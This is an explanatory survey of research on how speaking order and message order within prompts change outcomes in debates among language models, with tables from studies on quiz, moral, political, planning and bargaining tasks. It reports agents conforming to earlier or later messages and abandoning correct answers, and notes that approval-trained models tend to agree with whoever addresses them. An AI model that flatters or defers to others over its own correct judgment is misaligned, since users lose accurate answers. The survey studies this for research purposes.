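# Speaking order and position effects in conversations and debates between language models

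## How language models hold a conversation, and where order enters

Several language models can discuss a question by each giving an answer, reading what the others have written and answering again. At the end, the group has to settle on a result. Developers have built such groups to solve maths problems, grade essays, review software and detect phishing. The outcome can depend on the order in which the models speak, or the order in which their messages appear in the text that each model reads. Most research on the subject is called multi-agent debate, where an "agent" is a language model with a role in the discussion. The field is young. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of such debates, the earliest from 2023.

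### From transcript to prompt

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model trained only on web text may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which such a model may continue by asking about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with replies. They also use a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows which words came from the user and which from the model. The template turns the labelled messages into one sequence of tokens, which the model continues from the point where its next reply should begin.

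By default, a language model retains nothing from one reply to the next. OpenAI's programming guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". A programmer who manages the history by hand appends the model's last output to the input and sends everything again. A conversation among three models works the same way. A script calls the first model, stores its reply and inserts it into the second model's prompt, so the script's author decides which replies each model receives, and when.

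Earlier messages can be pasted in several ways. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, used a prompt that opens with "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents:", then lists the answers and asks for an updated response. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, put earlier messages into a "chat history" slot in a template that all their agents share. A script can also keep each earlier message as a separate labelled turn. The choice of layout can affect performance. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared separate turns with a history pasted into a single user turn, on a test in which a model uses software tools over several turns. Three small Qwen models all did about 6–8% better with separate turns, although the information was the same. That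 test involved no debate, but it gives researchers who study order a reason not to change the order and the layout together, because they could not then separate the two effects.

### The simultaneous and the sequential protocol

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with an arithmetic problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems, which is 595. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, get this problem and A's first answer is 225.

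In a simultaneous protocol, all three agents answer at once. A writes 225 while B and C, who have read only the question, do their own arithmetic. The script then pastes each agent's answer into the prompts of the other two and asks everyone to answer again. B and C therefore see A's 225 only after giving their own first answers.

In a sequential protocol, also called round-robin, the agents take turns. A again answers from the question alone and writes 225. The script gives that answer to B before B has written a word, and then gives both answers to C. Whatever B and C would have said unprompted, the transcript does not record it. If the script keeps the whole history, the agents have read the following by the time they write each message (A1 stands for A's message in round 1, and so on):

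| Message | Simultaneous protocol | Sequential protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | the question | the question |
| B1 | the question | the question, A1 |
| C1 | the question | the question, A1, B1 |
| A2 | the question, A1, B1, C1 | the question, A1, B1, C1 |
| B2 | the question, A1, B1, C1 | the question, A1, B1, C1, A2 |
| C2 | the question, A1, B1, C1 | the question, A1, B1, C1, A2, B2 |

The row for A2 looks the same in both columns, but in the simultaneous case B and C formed their opinions independently, whereas in the sequential case they had already seen A's. If they adopted A's answer of 225, their agreement looks like confirmation when A reads it.

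Both protocols are common. Of the 151 distinct systems that Motger and colleagues counted in their 141 studies, they classed 47.0% as simultaneous, 42.4% as sequential, and 8.0% as alternating between the two. In an early direct comparison, Chan and colleagues had three ChatGPT agents judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The sequential version matched human annotators 60% of the time and the simultaneous version 55%. The test had 80 questions, so the gap is only four questions, too few to rank the protocols. A much larger comparison shows that the protocol can change how a model behaves. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran both protocols on the same 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 was the least likely of the three to revise its verdict when all answered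 at once, but the most likely to conform to verdicts already given when they took turns.

### Vote, last agent or judge

Getting a result from a discussion requires a rule. Suppose the treasure-chest debate ends with A and B at 595 and C at 560.

Under a majority vote, the group's answer is 595. This is the usual rule when answers are short and easy to compare. Among the 97 systems for which Motger and colleagues could identify a formal rule, 46.4% used majority voting. When the agents give scores instead of choices, a script can average them, as Chan and colleagues do.

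If the last agent decides, the answer is 560. This rule suits a chain of specialists in which each adds an opinion and the last one makes the decision. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) built such a chain for credit applications in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. The fourth agent read the three earlier opinions and made the binding decision to approve or decline.

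A judge, meaning a model or person that reads the debate without taking part, could choose either number. Judges settled the outcome in 39.1% of the systems that Motger and colleagues reviewed, typically on tasks such as text evaluation or diagnosis, which have no short answers to count. Most judges see the full debate, though in some designs they see only a summary. Like the debaters, a judge reads a pasted transcript, so the order of the messages can affect the verdict too.

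Many systems add a stopping rule. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ended a debate as soon as all agents agreed, or after four rounds. Agreement in round 1 of a simultaneous debate means that every agent reached the same verdict independently, but in a sequential debate the agents after the first had already seen another agent's verdict.

### Four things that "order" can mean

In a debate, "order" can refer to at least four things. The first is which agent writes first, and so answers without having read the others. The second is which agent writes last, with everyone else's views in its prompt. Both depend on the speaking order, the sequence in which the agents write their messages. The third is a message's place in the display order, the sequence in which messages appear in the text a model reads. The fourth is who makes the final decision.

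Speaking order and display order are easy to confuse, because the transcript of a sequential debate usually lists messages in the order in which the agents wrote them. Chan and colleagues introduced their simultaneous protocol to cancel the effect of speaking order. No agent speaks before another within a round, but the script must still paste the finished answers one after another. If it always pastes the answers of agents A, B and C alphabetically, C's answer comes last in what both A and B read, while A's answer never comes last.

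A single edit to the script can change one of these things or all four:

| Edit to the script | Who writes first | Who writes last | Display order | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A and C in a sequential debate where the last agent decides | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Swap A and C in a sequential debate with a majority vote | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Shuffle finished answers before pasting them into the next prompts | same | same | changes | same |
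| Replace the majority vote with a judge | same | same | same | changes |

The first row describes the experiment by Bajaj and colleagues. Their four agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, and the researchers ran the chain in all 24 possible orders. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager spoke first, which the researchers attributed to early agents setting the frame for later ones. But whenever the risk manager speaks first, another agent makes the final decision. If the risk manager is the most cautious of the four, this supports the researchers' explanation, because approvals fell even though the most cautious agent did not have the final say. The size of the effect still reflects both the first speaker's influence and the change of decision-maker. The researchers also compared the chain with a parallel committee, in which four agents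 decide independently and a judge combines their votes. This comparison does not separate the two influences either, because the committee removes both the sequence and the last agent's authority.

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) takes a majority vote over the answers in the final round, so the decision rule does not depend on speaking order. Each team has one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, and the stronger model speaks either first in all four rounds or last in all four. The two sequences differ only in whether the stronger model opens or closes the debate, since the other eleven calls follow the same rotation. A gap in results therefore reflects both the added opening message and the missing closing one, along with any changes in what later agents write because the debate began differently. Xu and colleagues accordingly describe their comparison as capturing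 a total effect.

### Why people expected order to matter

Psychologists call the influence of early information on people's later judgments anchoring, an idea that goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work in the 1970s. *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, defines anchoring in group discussion as opinions voiced early influencing the outcome more than opinions voiced later. Its computer simulation suggests that this can happen even when nobody reasons badly. Simulated speakers take turns announcing how they rank three options, and each listener moves towards the announced ranking by an amount that depends on the speaker's standing. In groups of three, the first speaker's original ranking was closest to the group's final ranking, or tied for closest, in about 54% of runs. The figure was 25.4% for members who neither spoke first nor had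 the highest standing.

In the best-known experiments on conformity, run in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Each participant answered after hearing several others, who were secretly working for Asch, give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated that answer in roughly a third of these trials, although people judging alone almost never made the mistake. Their situation resembles that of agent C in a sequential debate. But in the basic experiment the majority was unanimous and always spoke before the participant, so the results show how strongly a united group can influence one member, but not how much of that influence came from the speaking order. Economists have a related idea, the information cascade, in which later speakers copy earlier ones and disregard their own information.

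### One order out of many

Motger and colleagues found that the order of agents in sequential debates is "seldom controlled or reported". Their review covers debate studies in general, but safety tests of multi-agent systems face the same problem. Three agents can speak in 6 orders, four in 24 and five in 120. Suppose an evaluator runs a three-agent system only in the order A, B, C and finds that it carries out 5% of harmful requests. That rate was measured for one order only. If the developer later moves the agent that checks for harm from the end of the chain to the start, the resulting system is untested, even though the models and their instructions are the same. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Gradient Institute in Australia, includes the order of contributions among the settings that an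 evaluator can vary when testing whether agents reinforce one another's errors. It suggests that random or rotating orders may give more balanced participation than a fixed sequence, in which the first contributors can anchor the rest.

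## Speaking order: what changes when an agent answers first or last

The total effect of speaking order covers everything that changes when an agent moves to a different position, including what the other agents then write. A developer choosing between two orders needs to know the total effect, because all of these changes will affect users. The total effect is less helpful for explaining why one order works better, since several things change at once.

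### One strong agent and two weak ones

Xu and colleagues measured this effect with one strong agent that spoke either before or after two weak ones. They built ten teams from seven models, all now well behind the best. The strong agent was either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and the weak agents were two copies of one of five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small or Ministral 14B. Answering alone, the strong agents averaged 62.3% and the weak ones 41.3%.

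Each team debated 798 multiple-choice questions: all 198 from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and 200 each from MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines), and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems). Ten teams and four question sets give 40 matched comparisons of the two orders.

To see whose view prevailed in the debate, the researchers first asked each model every question alone. They kept only the questions on which the strong and weak models gave different answers alone and the group ended on one of those two answers. The strong agent's influence is the percentage of these questions on which the group ended on its answer, and the weak side's influence is the remaining percentage.

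One question asks how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel to its shaft. Answering alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly picked the diameter of the shaft (option B), and Flash-Lite picked the thickness of the key (option H). When Flash, the strong agent, spoke last, the group settled on H. The first row below shows this case, and the other four are invented to complete the example.

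| Question | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Group's answer | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | H | H | for the weak side |
| 2 | A | C | A | for the strong agent |
| 3 | D | B | D | for the strong agent |
| 4 | C | C | C | left out: no initial disagreement |
| 5 | A | D | E | left out: neither side's answer |

Three questions count and the strong agent prevails on two, so its influence is 67%. In the real data about 45% of questions counted.

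Across all 40 cells, the strong agent's influence averaged 79.84% when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.78% with the strong agent first and 66.43% with it last.

| Question set | Influence, strong first | Influence, strong last | Accuracy, strong first | Accuracy, strong last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.21% | 63.15% | 75.00% | 73.90% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.75% | 53.63% | 60.71% | 58.59% |
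| SuperGPQA | 81.06% | 45.23% | 53.95% | 49.30% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.35% | 73.32% | 85.45% | 83.95% |
| All four | 79.84% | 58.83% | 68.78% | 66.43% |

In all 40 cells, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first, though the gap ranged from 0.1 to 58.5 percentage points. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 cells, lower in eight and equal in two. It was higher in all ten SuperGPQA cells and in 20 of the 30 cells from the other three question sets. The average differences in influence and accuracy are both statistically significant. However, the 40 cells share two strong models and four question sets, so they are weaker evidence than 40 unrelated experiments.

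A 21-point change in influence is compatible with a 2.3-point change in accuracy because influence covers only the 45% of questions that count, so 21 points is roughly nine questions in every hundred overall. Accuracy rises only when the group moves from a wrong answer to a right one, and on some of those nine questions the weak side was right, while on others both sides were wrong.

The strong agent also had some influence when it spoke last. It was outnumbered two to one, so its influence would have been close to zero if all three agents had kept their standalone answers. In both orders, the group also did better than the strong model alone.

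Speaking last reduced the strong agent's influence less when that agent was much more capable than its partners. Averaged across conditions, Gemini 3 Flash's influence fell from 86.8% when it spoke first to 69.5% when it spoke last. Gemini 2.5 Flash is closer in ability to the weak models, and its influence fell from 72.9% to 48.2%, so it lost more than half of its disagreements when it spoke last. In a statistical model fitted by Xu and colleagues, the influence gained by speaking first shrank by about 0.39 points for each extra percentage point by which the strong model outscored the weak one when each answered alone. They found no such trend for accuracy.

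### Speaking first, or speaking before the majority?

Xu and colleagues showed that a strong agent has more influence when it speaks before two weak agents than when it speaks after them, which they call a first-speaker bias. They never tested the strong agent in the middle, so their result doesn't show whether its influence would drop as soon as one agent spoke ahead of it, or only once two had.

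The difference matters because the two weak agents probably tended to agree. They were copies of one model run at temperature 0, a setting at which a model picks the most likely next word, so copies given the same prompt usually answer alike. The second copy had also read the first one's answer. A strong agent that spoke last would therefore often have started by reading two matching answers that contradicted its own. A strong agent that spoke first read no answers beforehand, and the next agent read only the strong agent's. This design doesn't separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of not facing a united majority.

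The debate about the key shows another way in which speaking last can hurt. Both weak agents wrote that the thickness of the key was the criterion. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strong agent, then wrote the same thing, and all three kept that answer through the fourth round. The right answer, the diameter of the shaft, never appeared in the transcript, so the weak agents had no chance to consider it. When the researchers prompted the strong agent to be less agreeable, it wrote "diameter", and both weak agents adopted that answer in the next round. The influence measure counts a right answer that no agent states the same way as one that is stated and rejected, so it cannot show how often each occurred.

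An agent that speaks first in round 1 avoids this kind of loss because it has read nothing that could change its answer. That may explain much of the 21-point gap, but this is an inference from the design and one illustrative debate. Longer debates would probably not have closed the gap, because in a pilot on 50 GPQA Diamond questions, agreement and accuracy had both largely levelled off by round 4.

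Debates between two agents offer a partial check, because neither side can have a majority. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, ran thousands of one-on-one debates on topics such as whether museums should be free. Each agent argued an assigned side and tried to convince the other. The researchers were mainly studying rudeness, but they also recorded how often the agent that opened the debate won:

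| Model | Opener argues for | Opener argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 57.8% | 62.3% |

Without a first-speaker advantage, the figures would be near 50%. The advantage can therefore arise without a majority. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the opening argument acts as an anchor, and that models trained on human approval tend to agree with whoever addresses them.

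Part of the opener's advantage could also come from turn-taking. The second agent reads an opposing argument before it first writes, while the opener reads its first one a turn later. Suppose both are equally likely to give way after any given number of opposing arguments, and the debate ends when one of them does. The second agent reaches each number sooner, so it will give way first more often. Win rates alone cannot show how much of the advantage comes from persuasion and how much from this difference in timing.

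An older experiment suggests that the number of opponents also matters. In *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 debate ChatGPT, with ChatGPT speaking first. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-4 won 89.4% of disagreements. When they added a third debater, the older OpenAI model Davinci-003, and had GPT-4 speak last, its share fell to 60.3% and the group's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 86.0%. GPT-4 alone scored 95.2%.

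GPT-4 did not speak first in either debate, so giving up the first turn cannot explain its loss of influence. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the second is split among three debaters instead of two and the sets of disputed questions differ. Still, the result is consistent with a strong agent losing more influence when it follows two weaker agents than when it follows one.

### Agents that answer independently first

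If late speakers do badly because their own answers never enter the transcript, having every agent answer before the debate should reduce the effect of order. Xiong and colleagues happened to use such a design. Both models first answered each question independently and gave a short argument. They then took turns debating the questions they disagreed on, and could see each other's arguments.

In one of the earliest tests of speaking order, the researchers also reversed the order in which the two models debated. They tested two pairs of models on two sets of questions. The second set, e-CARE, tests reasoning about causes.

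| Pair | Question set | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Davinci-003 | PIQA | 84.60% | 84.44% |
| ChatGPT, Davinci-003 | e-CARE | 83.74% or 84.74% | 82.52% |
| ChatGPT, an earlier ChatGPT version | PIQA | 82.70% | 81.34% |
| ChatGPT, an earlier ChatGPT version | e-CARE | 81.95% | 81.81% |

Accuracy fell in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. (The paper prints two different values for one of the e-CARE scores.) Xiong and colleagues concluded that their main findings did not depend on the order. They attributed the first pair's drop to Davinci-003, which was built to continue text rather than to chat. They thought it might mislead the debate when it spoke first.

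These small changes do not contradict the 2026 results, because Xu and colleagues also found an average accuracy difference of only about two points. Their large effect was on influence, and Xiong and colleagues did not report how the reversal changed each model's share of the disagreements. The test also does not show whether answering independently first protects the later speaker.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, also collected independent answers before any discussion and found no significant effect of "debate order". They used the term for the order in which agents discussed the characters in a logic puzzle, each of whom was a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The agents discussed one character at a time, in an order that either the researchers fixed or the agents agreed on. The researchers did not compare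 an agent speaking first with the same agent speaking last.

In a regression on 745 results, this choice of topic order was associated with a difference of 3.5 percentage points (standard error 1.9) in the share of characters that the group identified correctly. The difference in agreement among the agents was 0.2 points (standard error 1.7). Plausible values for the accuracy difference run from about zero to seven points, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest effect even for topic order, and it provides no evidence on whether the first speaker has an advantage.

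### Political debates: an early effect that mostly fades

Debates about political opinions have no correct answer. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) set up debates among three Llama 3.2 agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated politics. Each agent gave an opening statement, argued for ten rounds and gave a closing statement. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored every statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a position on the topic.

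Bandaru and colleagues ran all six possible speaking orders. Order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in debates on three of their four topics (abortion, climate change and gun violence). The effect was concentrated in the opening statements and first rounds. All three agents leaned further right when the Republican had spoken first and further left when the Democrat had. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened the debate. The researchers gave no effect sizes, so it is unclear how large the early shift was. For the rest of their experiments, they let the neutral agent speak first to keep either partisan from setting the tone.

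This effect faded, unlike the one in the debate about the key, where the first answer lasted to the end. This is probably because the political agents had no need to agree. Each had instructions to play a certain kind of person, and the partisans were also told to win over the neutral agent. A Republican agent that drifted left in round 1 still had its Republican description in the prompt in round 10, whereas an agent in a quiz has no reminder of the answer it would have given alone.

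Telling agents that the debate was ending could also explain this result. In a separate test, Bandaru and colleagues found that this announcement changed what agents wrote in their final statements. The neutral agent, for example, moved further back towards its opening attitude when asked for a closing statement than when asked for one more ordinary round. If the announcement pulls attitudes towards the same place whatever came before, the effect of order could disappear in the closing statements without having worn off during the debate. Comparing round 10 scores across the six orders would help to separate the two explanations.

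### Travel plans: an advantage for later speakers

In *AI Tour Meeting*, Kikuta (2026) found a case where speaking first was a disadvantage. Three agents, each with its own preferences, planned a day trip together. All three ran on the small model Qwen3.5-9B. On its turn, an agent could search for information or question another agent, and then propose an itinerary or declare itself satisfied with the current one. The other two voted on each proposal. The agents took turns in a fixed order until all three had declared themselves satisfied or the meeting reached its limit.

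Kikuta prepared 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict. At the lowest level the agents' preferences aligned, at the middle level they partly overlapped, and at the highest level at least one agent had to give something up. Each meeting ran three times, with the agents rotated so that each spoke once in every position. An agent with unusual tastes would have trouble getting a plan accepted from any position, and the rotation keeps such an agent from making one position look worse than another.

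When the agents' preferences aligned, the number of accepted proposals did not differ significantly by speaking position. At the other two levels of alignment, the second and third speakers got significantly more proposals accepted than the first. Kikuta's explanation is that later speakers can learn from earlier proposals and votes what the others will accept. The meetings support this explanation, since first speakers whose proposals passed had usually asked the others for their views beforehand. Later speakers often succeeded without asking because they had already learned those views from the discussion.

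In the quiz debates, reading the others first could lead an agent to abandon its correct answer, but here an agent had to learn the others' wishes before it could write a good proposal. Later speakers wrote more acceptable plans, which is good for the group, but the acceptance rate does not show whether they got their own way more often. A later speaker's plan may pass because it gives the others more of what they want and the speaker less.

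Speaking first can lead an agent to reveal more private information, even when its outcome is no worse. In *CalBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents schedule meetings while trying to protect private information, first speakers had an average excess privacy loss of 4.71 on the benchmark's scale, against 3.78 for later speakers. The quality of the schedule for the agent, measured as excess cost, did not differ significantly (1.84 against 1.86). The first speaker has to suggest times, or rule them out, before it knows how much the others will reveal.

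Price bargaining also involves conflicting interests and private information, but speaking order affects it differently. In simulated sales with GPT and Gemini models, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a lower average price when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. A low opening offer may pull later offers towards it. It also reveals little about the most the buyer would pay, whereas an agent proposing a meeting time or an itinerary has to commit to specifics that others may reject.

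### Which tasks favour early speakers, and which favour late ones

These experiments differ in too many ways for any single feature to explain their results. The suggestions below are inferences that fit the evidence, but nobody has tested them by changing one feature at a time.

Early speakers should do best when all the agents are answering the same question, could each answer it alone, and must end up agreeing. In that case, a later agent gains little from reading the others' answers beyond a check on its own, and it risks dropping a correct answer. The risk should be greater when the earlier agents already agree, and smaller when the later agent is much more capable than they are. Having each agent independently write down an answer before the debate should also reduce the risk, provided that every agent can read those answers.

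Late speakers should do best when a good contribution depends on facts only the other agents have, such as their preferences, budgets or free hours. The advantage should shrink if the others readily share this information when asked, because a first speaker can collect it before making a proposal, as Kikuta's successful first speakers did. Bargaining over a single number seems to be an exception, since an opening offer can shift the other side's expectations while revealing little.

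The effect of speaking order depends on the model as well as the task. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's sequential moral debates, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed earlier speakers much more readily than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. A team of models that keep their own answers would probably show a smaller first-speaker advantage than the teams in the quiz debates, whatever the task.

Nor does an advantage for early speakers carry over to the display order, where the messages listed later can have more influence.

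Many practical tasks have some features that can favor speaking early and others that can favor speaking late. For example, agents choosing a supplier for a company have to get the technical facts right, which each could do alone, and reconcile the wishes of several departments. The agent with the best technical judgment might do better speaking early, while the agent trying to find a compromise might do better speaking late. None of these experiments varied both features within one task, so a developer would have to test such a system with several speaking orders to find out which effect is larger.

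## Display order: what changes when a message is moved within the prompt

A script can change the display order, the sequence in which a model reads finished messages, without changing their wording. Suppose that agents A, B and C have each answered the treasure-chest question alone, and that A got 595 while B and C got 560. When the script builds B's next prompt, it can put A's answer above or below C's. It can also put B's own earlier answer before or after the others, and use a different order for each agent. In a group of ten, each agent reads nine answers from others, which the script can list in 362,880 different orders.

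Display order is easier to isolate than speaking order, because moving a finished message changes nothing but its position.

### Ten agents and four ways to list their answers

The main evidence on display order in debates comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. They used a simultaneous protocol with several copies of one model, and compared four ways of arranging the list of first answers that each copy read before updating its own:

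- **Fixed:** every agent keeps the position it had at the start.
- **Random:** the script shuffles the positions before each debate.
- **Correct-first:** agents whose answers are right come at the top.
- **Correct-last:** agents whose answers are right come at the bottom.

They ran each version 20 times with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on two sets of reasoning questions. In Logical Deduction, the model has to work out the order of objects from a few clues, and in Geometric Shapes it has to identify the shape a text describes. The models were significantly more accurate with the correct-last order than with the other orders (p < 0.0001).

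Besides accuracy, Zhang and colleagues used two measures of what happens within the group. One of these, log-likelihood, reflects how many agents are right. An earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), gives an example with ten agents. If nine end on the right answer, the score for that question is the base-2 logarithm of 0.9, or −0.152. If all ten do, the score is 0, the maximum. Accuracy is the same in both cases because the group is right each time.

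The other measure, entropy, shows how widely the answers are spread. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents giving each answer. If ten agents split eight, one and one across three answers, the entropy is 0.92. It is 0 whenever the group is unanimous, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

Listing correct answers last gave the best log-likelihood and the lowest entropy, so more agents were right and they agreed more. Listing correct answers first lowered accuracy, but it could still produce more agreement than a fixed or random order, as it did for the 3B model on Geometric Shapes. Listing similar answers together seems to help a group converge, including on a wrong answer.

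The researchers then compared the fixed and correct-last orders on nine models, with ten agents and one debate round. They added MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The table shows accuracy in the fixed order, accuracy in the correct-last order, and the gain in percentage points:

| Model | Logical Deduction | Geometric Shapes | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.2 → 64.0 (+22.8) | 25.2 → 48.0 (+22.8) | 69.6 → 76.2 (+6.6) |
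| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 → 81.8 (+11.4) | 64.8 → 76.0 (+11.2) | 74.4 → 80.4 (+6.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.0 → 89.6 (+13.6) | 65.2 → 89.6 (+24.4) | 87.2 → 91.8 (+4.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.6 → 99.6 (0) | 79.6 → 81.6 (+2.0) | 90.2 → 92.2 (+2.0) |
| GLM-4-Flash | 58.4 → 72.8 (+14.4) | 50.8 → 62.4 (+11.6) | 51.2 → 53.2 (+2.0) |
| GLM-4-FlashX | 60.4 → 70.0 (+9.6) | 49.2 → 62.0 (+12.8) | 53.4 → 55.2 (+1.8) |
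| Qwen-Turbo | 82.4 → 91.6 (+9.2) | 58.4 → 64.8 (+6.4) | 78.2 → 80.2 (+2.0) |
| Qwen-Plus | 94.0 → 94.0 (0) | 65.2 → 69.6 (+4.4) | 79.8 → 80.8 (+1.0) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 → 90.4 (+3.2) | 72.2 → 76.0 (+3.8) | 76.4 → 76.4 (0) |

Putting correct answers last raised accuracy by an average of 9.4 points on Logical Deduction, 11.0 on Geometric Shapes and 2.9 on MATH-500 across the nine models, and no model did worse. The largest gain was 24.4 points, although the paper's abstract gives the improvement as "up to 22%". Two of the gains printed in the paper, 4.0 for GPT-4o-mini on Geometric Shapes and 1.6 for GLM-4-Flash on MATH-500, also differ slightly from the gains calculated from its own accuracies.

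Moving the correct answers can help only when some agents are right and others are wrong. This limits the gain for a model that is nearly always right, such as the 14B DeepSeek model on Logical Deduction. High accuracy may not explain GPT-4o-mini's small gain on Geometric Shapes, where it got more than a quarter of the questions wrong with the fixed order. Either its ten copies often made the same mistake or position affected it less, but accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

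Developers cannot use the correct-last order in practice because building it requires the answer key, and with the key they would not need a debate. The gains measure how sensitive the group is to position. Zhang and colleagues treat the order as an idealised reference point for their own method, which uses agreement among agents in place of the key.

### Why shuffling made little difference to accuracy

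The fixed and random orders had similar accuracy in the 20 repetitions, but this doesn't show that display order hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed order is one sample from the possible random orders. Their agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, so the agent in the last position was no more likely to be right than any other. Over many questions, correct answers appeared early about as often as late in both conditions, so the effects of position largely cancelled out.

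The cancellation depends on the agents being interchangeable. If the agent in the last position were a stronger model, or always played the critic, a fixed order would favour the same agent on every question, and shuffling could change the group's accuracy. Even with identical agents, the order can change whether the group gets a particular question right without changing its average score.

### Forty right answers and forty wrong ones

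In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong messages and changed only their order. They picked three Logical Deduction questions, one of which asks which of seven vehicles at a car show is the second-newest. The station wagon is the newest, the sedan is the third-newest and the minivan is newer than the sedan, so the answer is the minivan.

For each question, the researchers sampled 400 answers from Qwen2.5-7B and kept 40 right ones and 40 wrong ones, each with its reasoning. They pasted these into a prompt one after another, and had a model answer ten times at each length from 1 message to 80. They repeated the whole procedure five times. At the full length of 80 messages, the model was right this often:

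| Model and question | Right messages last | Alternating | Wrong messages last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, vehicles | 94% | 56% | 0% |
| 7B, fruit prices | 100% | 44% | 4% |
| 7B, books on a shelf | 78% | 14% | 2% |
| 3B, vehicles | 78% | 42% | 0% |
| 3B, fruit prices | 68% | 38% | 18% |
| 3B, books on a shelf | 78% | 24% | 12% |

Late messages changed the 7B model's accuracy even when early ones outnumbered them four to one. After 40 right messages, the model was right 98–100% of the time. Adding ten wrong messages after them cut this to 50%, 52% and 20% on the three questions. Adding ten right messages after 40 wrong ones raised accuracy from 0–2% to 62%, 94% and 52%.

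Shorter prompts showed a similar pattern, but the 7B model did not always follow the last message when it had read one right message and one wrong one. The alternating sequence evidently began with a right message, since the model was right 84–100% of the time after reading only the first. When a wrong message followed, accuracy fell to 6% on the vehicles and 4% on the books, but only to 78% on the fruit.

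These are extreme results from small models. The researchers chose questions on which the 7B model's own answers were divided, which probably made it easier to sway, and few debates involve 80 full solutions. Still, the experiment shows that position can outweigh a large majority. The last message didn't succeed by rebutting the others, because the answers were sampled independently.

### Where position matters less

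Three years earlier, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a simpler test in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, which develops a way for models to exchange embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, instead of words. Their usual prompt showed a debater the other debater's answer before its own. They swapped the two answers, both in debates through embeddings and in debates in words.

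The swap made a negligible difference when the two debaters ran at similar temperatures, probably because similar debaters give similar answers and swapping two messages that agree changes little. It could make a significant difference when the temperatures were far apart, so that one debater wrote much more variable text than the other. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' test, this one moved an agent's own answer relative to someone else's, so any effect could involve how readily agents keep their own answers as well as a preference for late text.

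Effects are also smaller when answers are sorted by each model's overall accuracy instead of by whether each answer is correct. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a summarising model read five models' answers and gave a final one. Listing the answers from the least to the most accurate model, rather than the reverse, raised the summariser's accuracy from 50.0% to 52.4% on competition maths, from 79.2% to 80.6% on causal reasoning and from 38.5% to 40.6% on MMLU-Pro.

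A developer could build this order in practice, since it requires only past scores. But a model's past score only weakly predicts whether its current answer is right. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the five models on the maths problems, solved only about half of them, so in many lists the answer at the bottom would have been wrong even though it came from the most accurate model. When the prompt also stated each model's accuracy, the advantage of putting better models last was 3.0 points on maths and 1.4 on causal reasoning, and it disappeared on MMLU-Pro.

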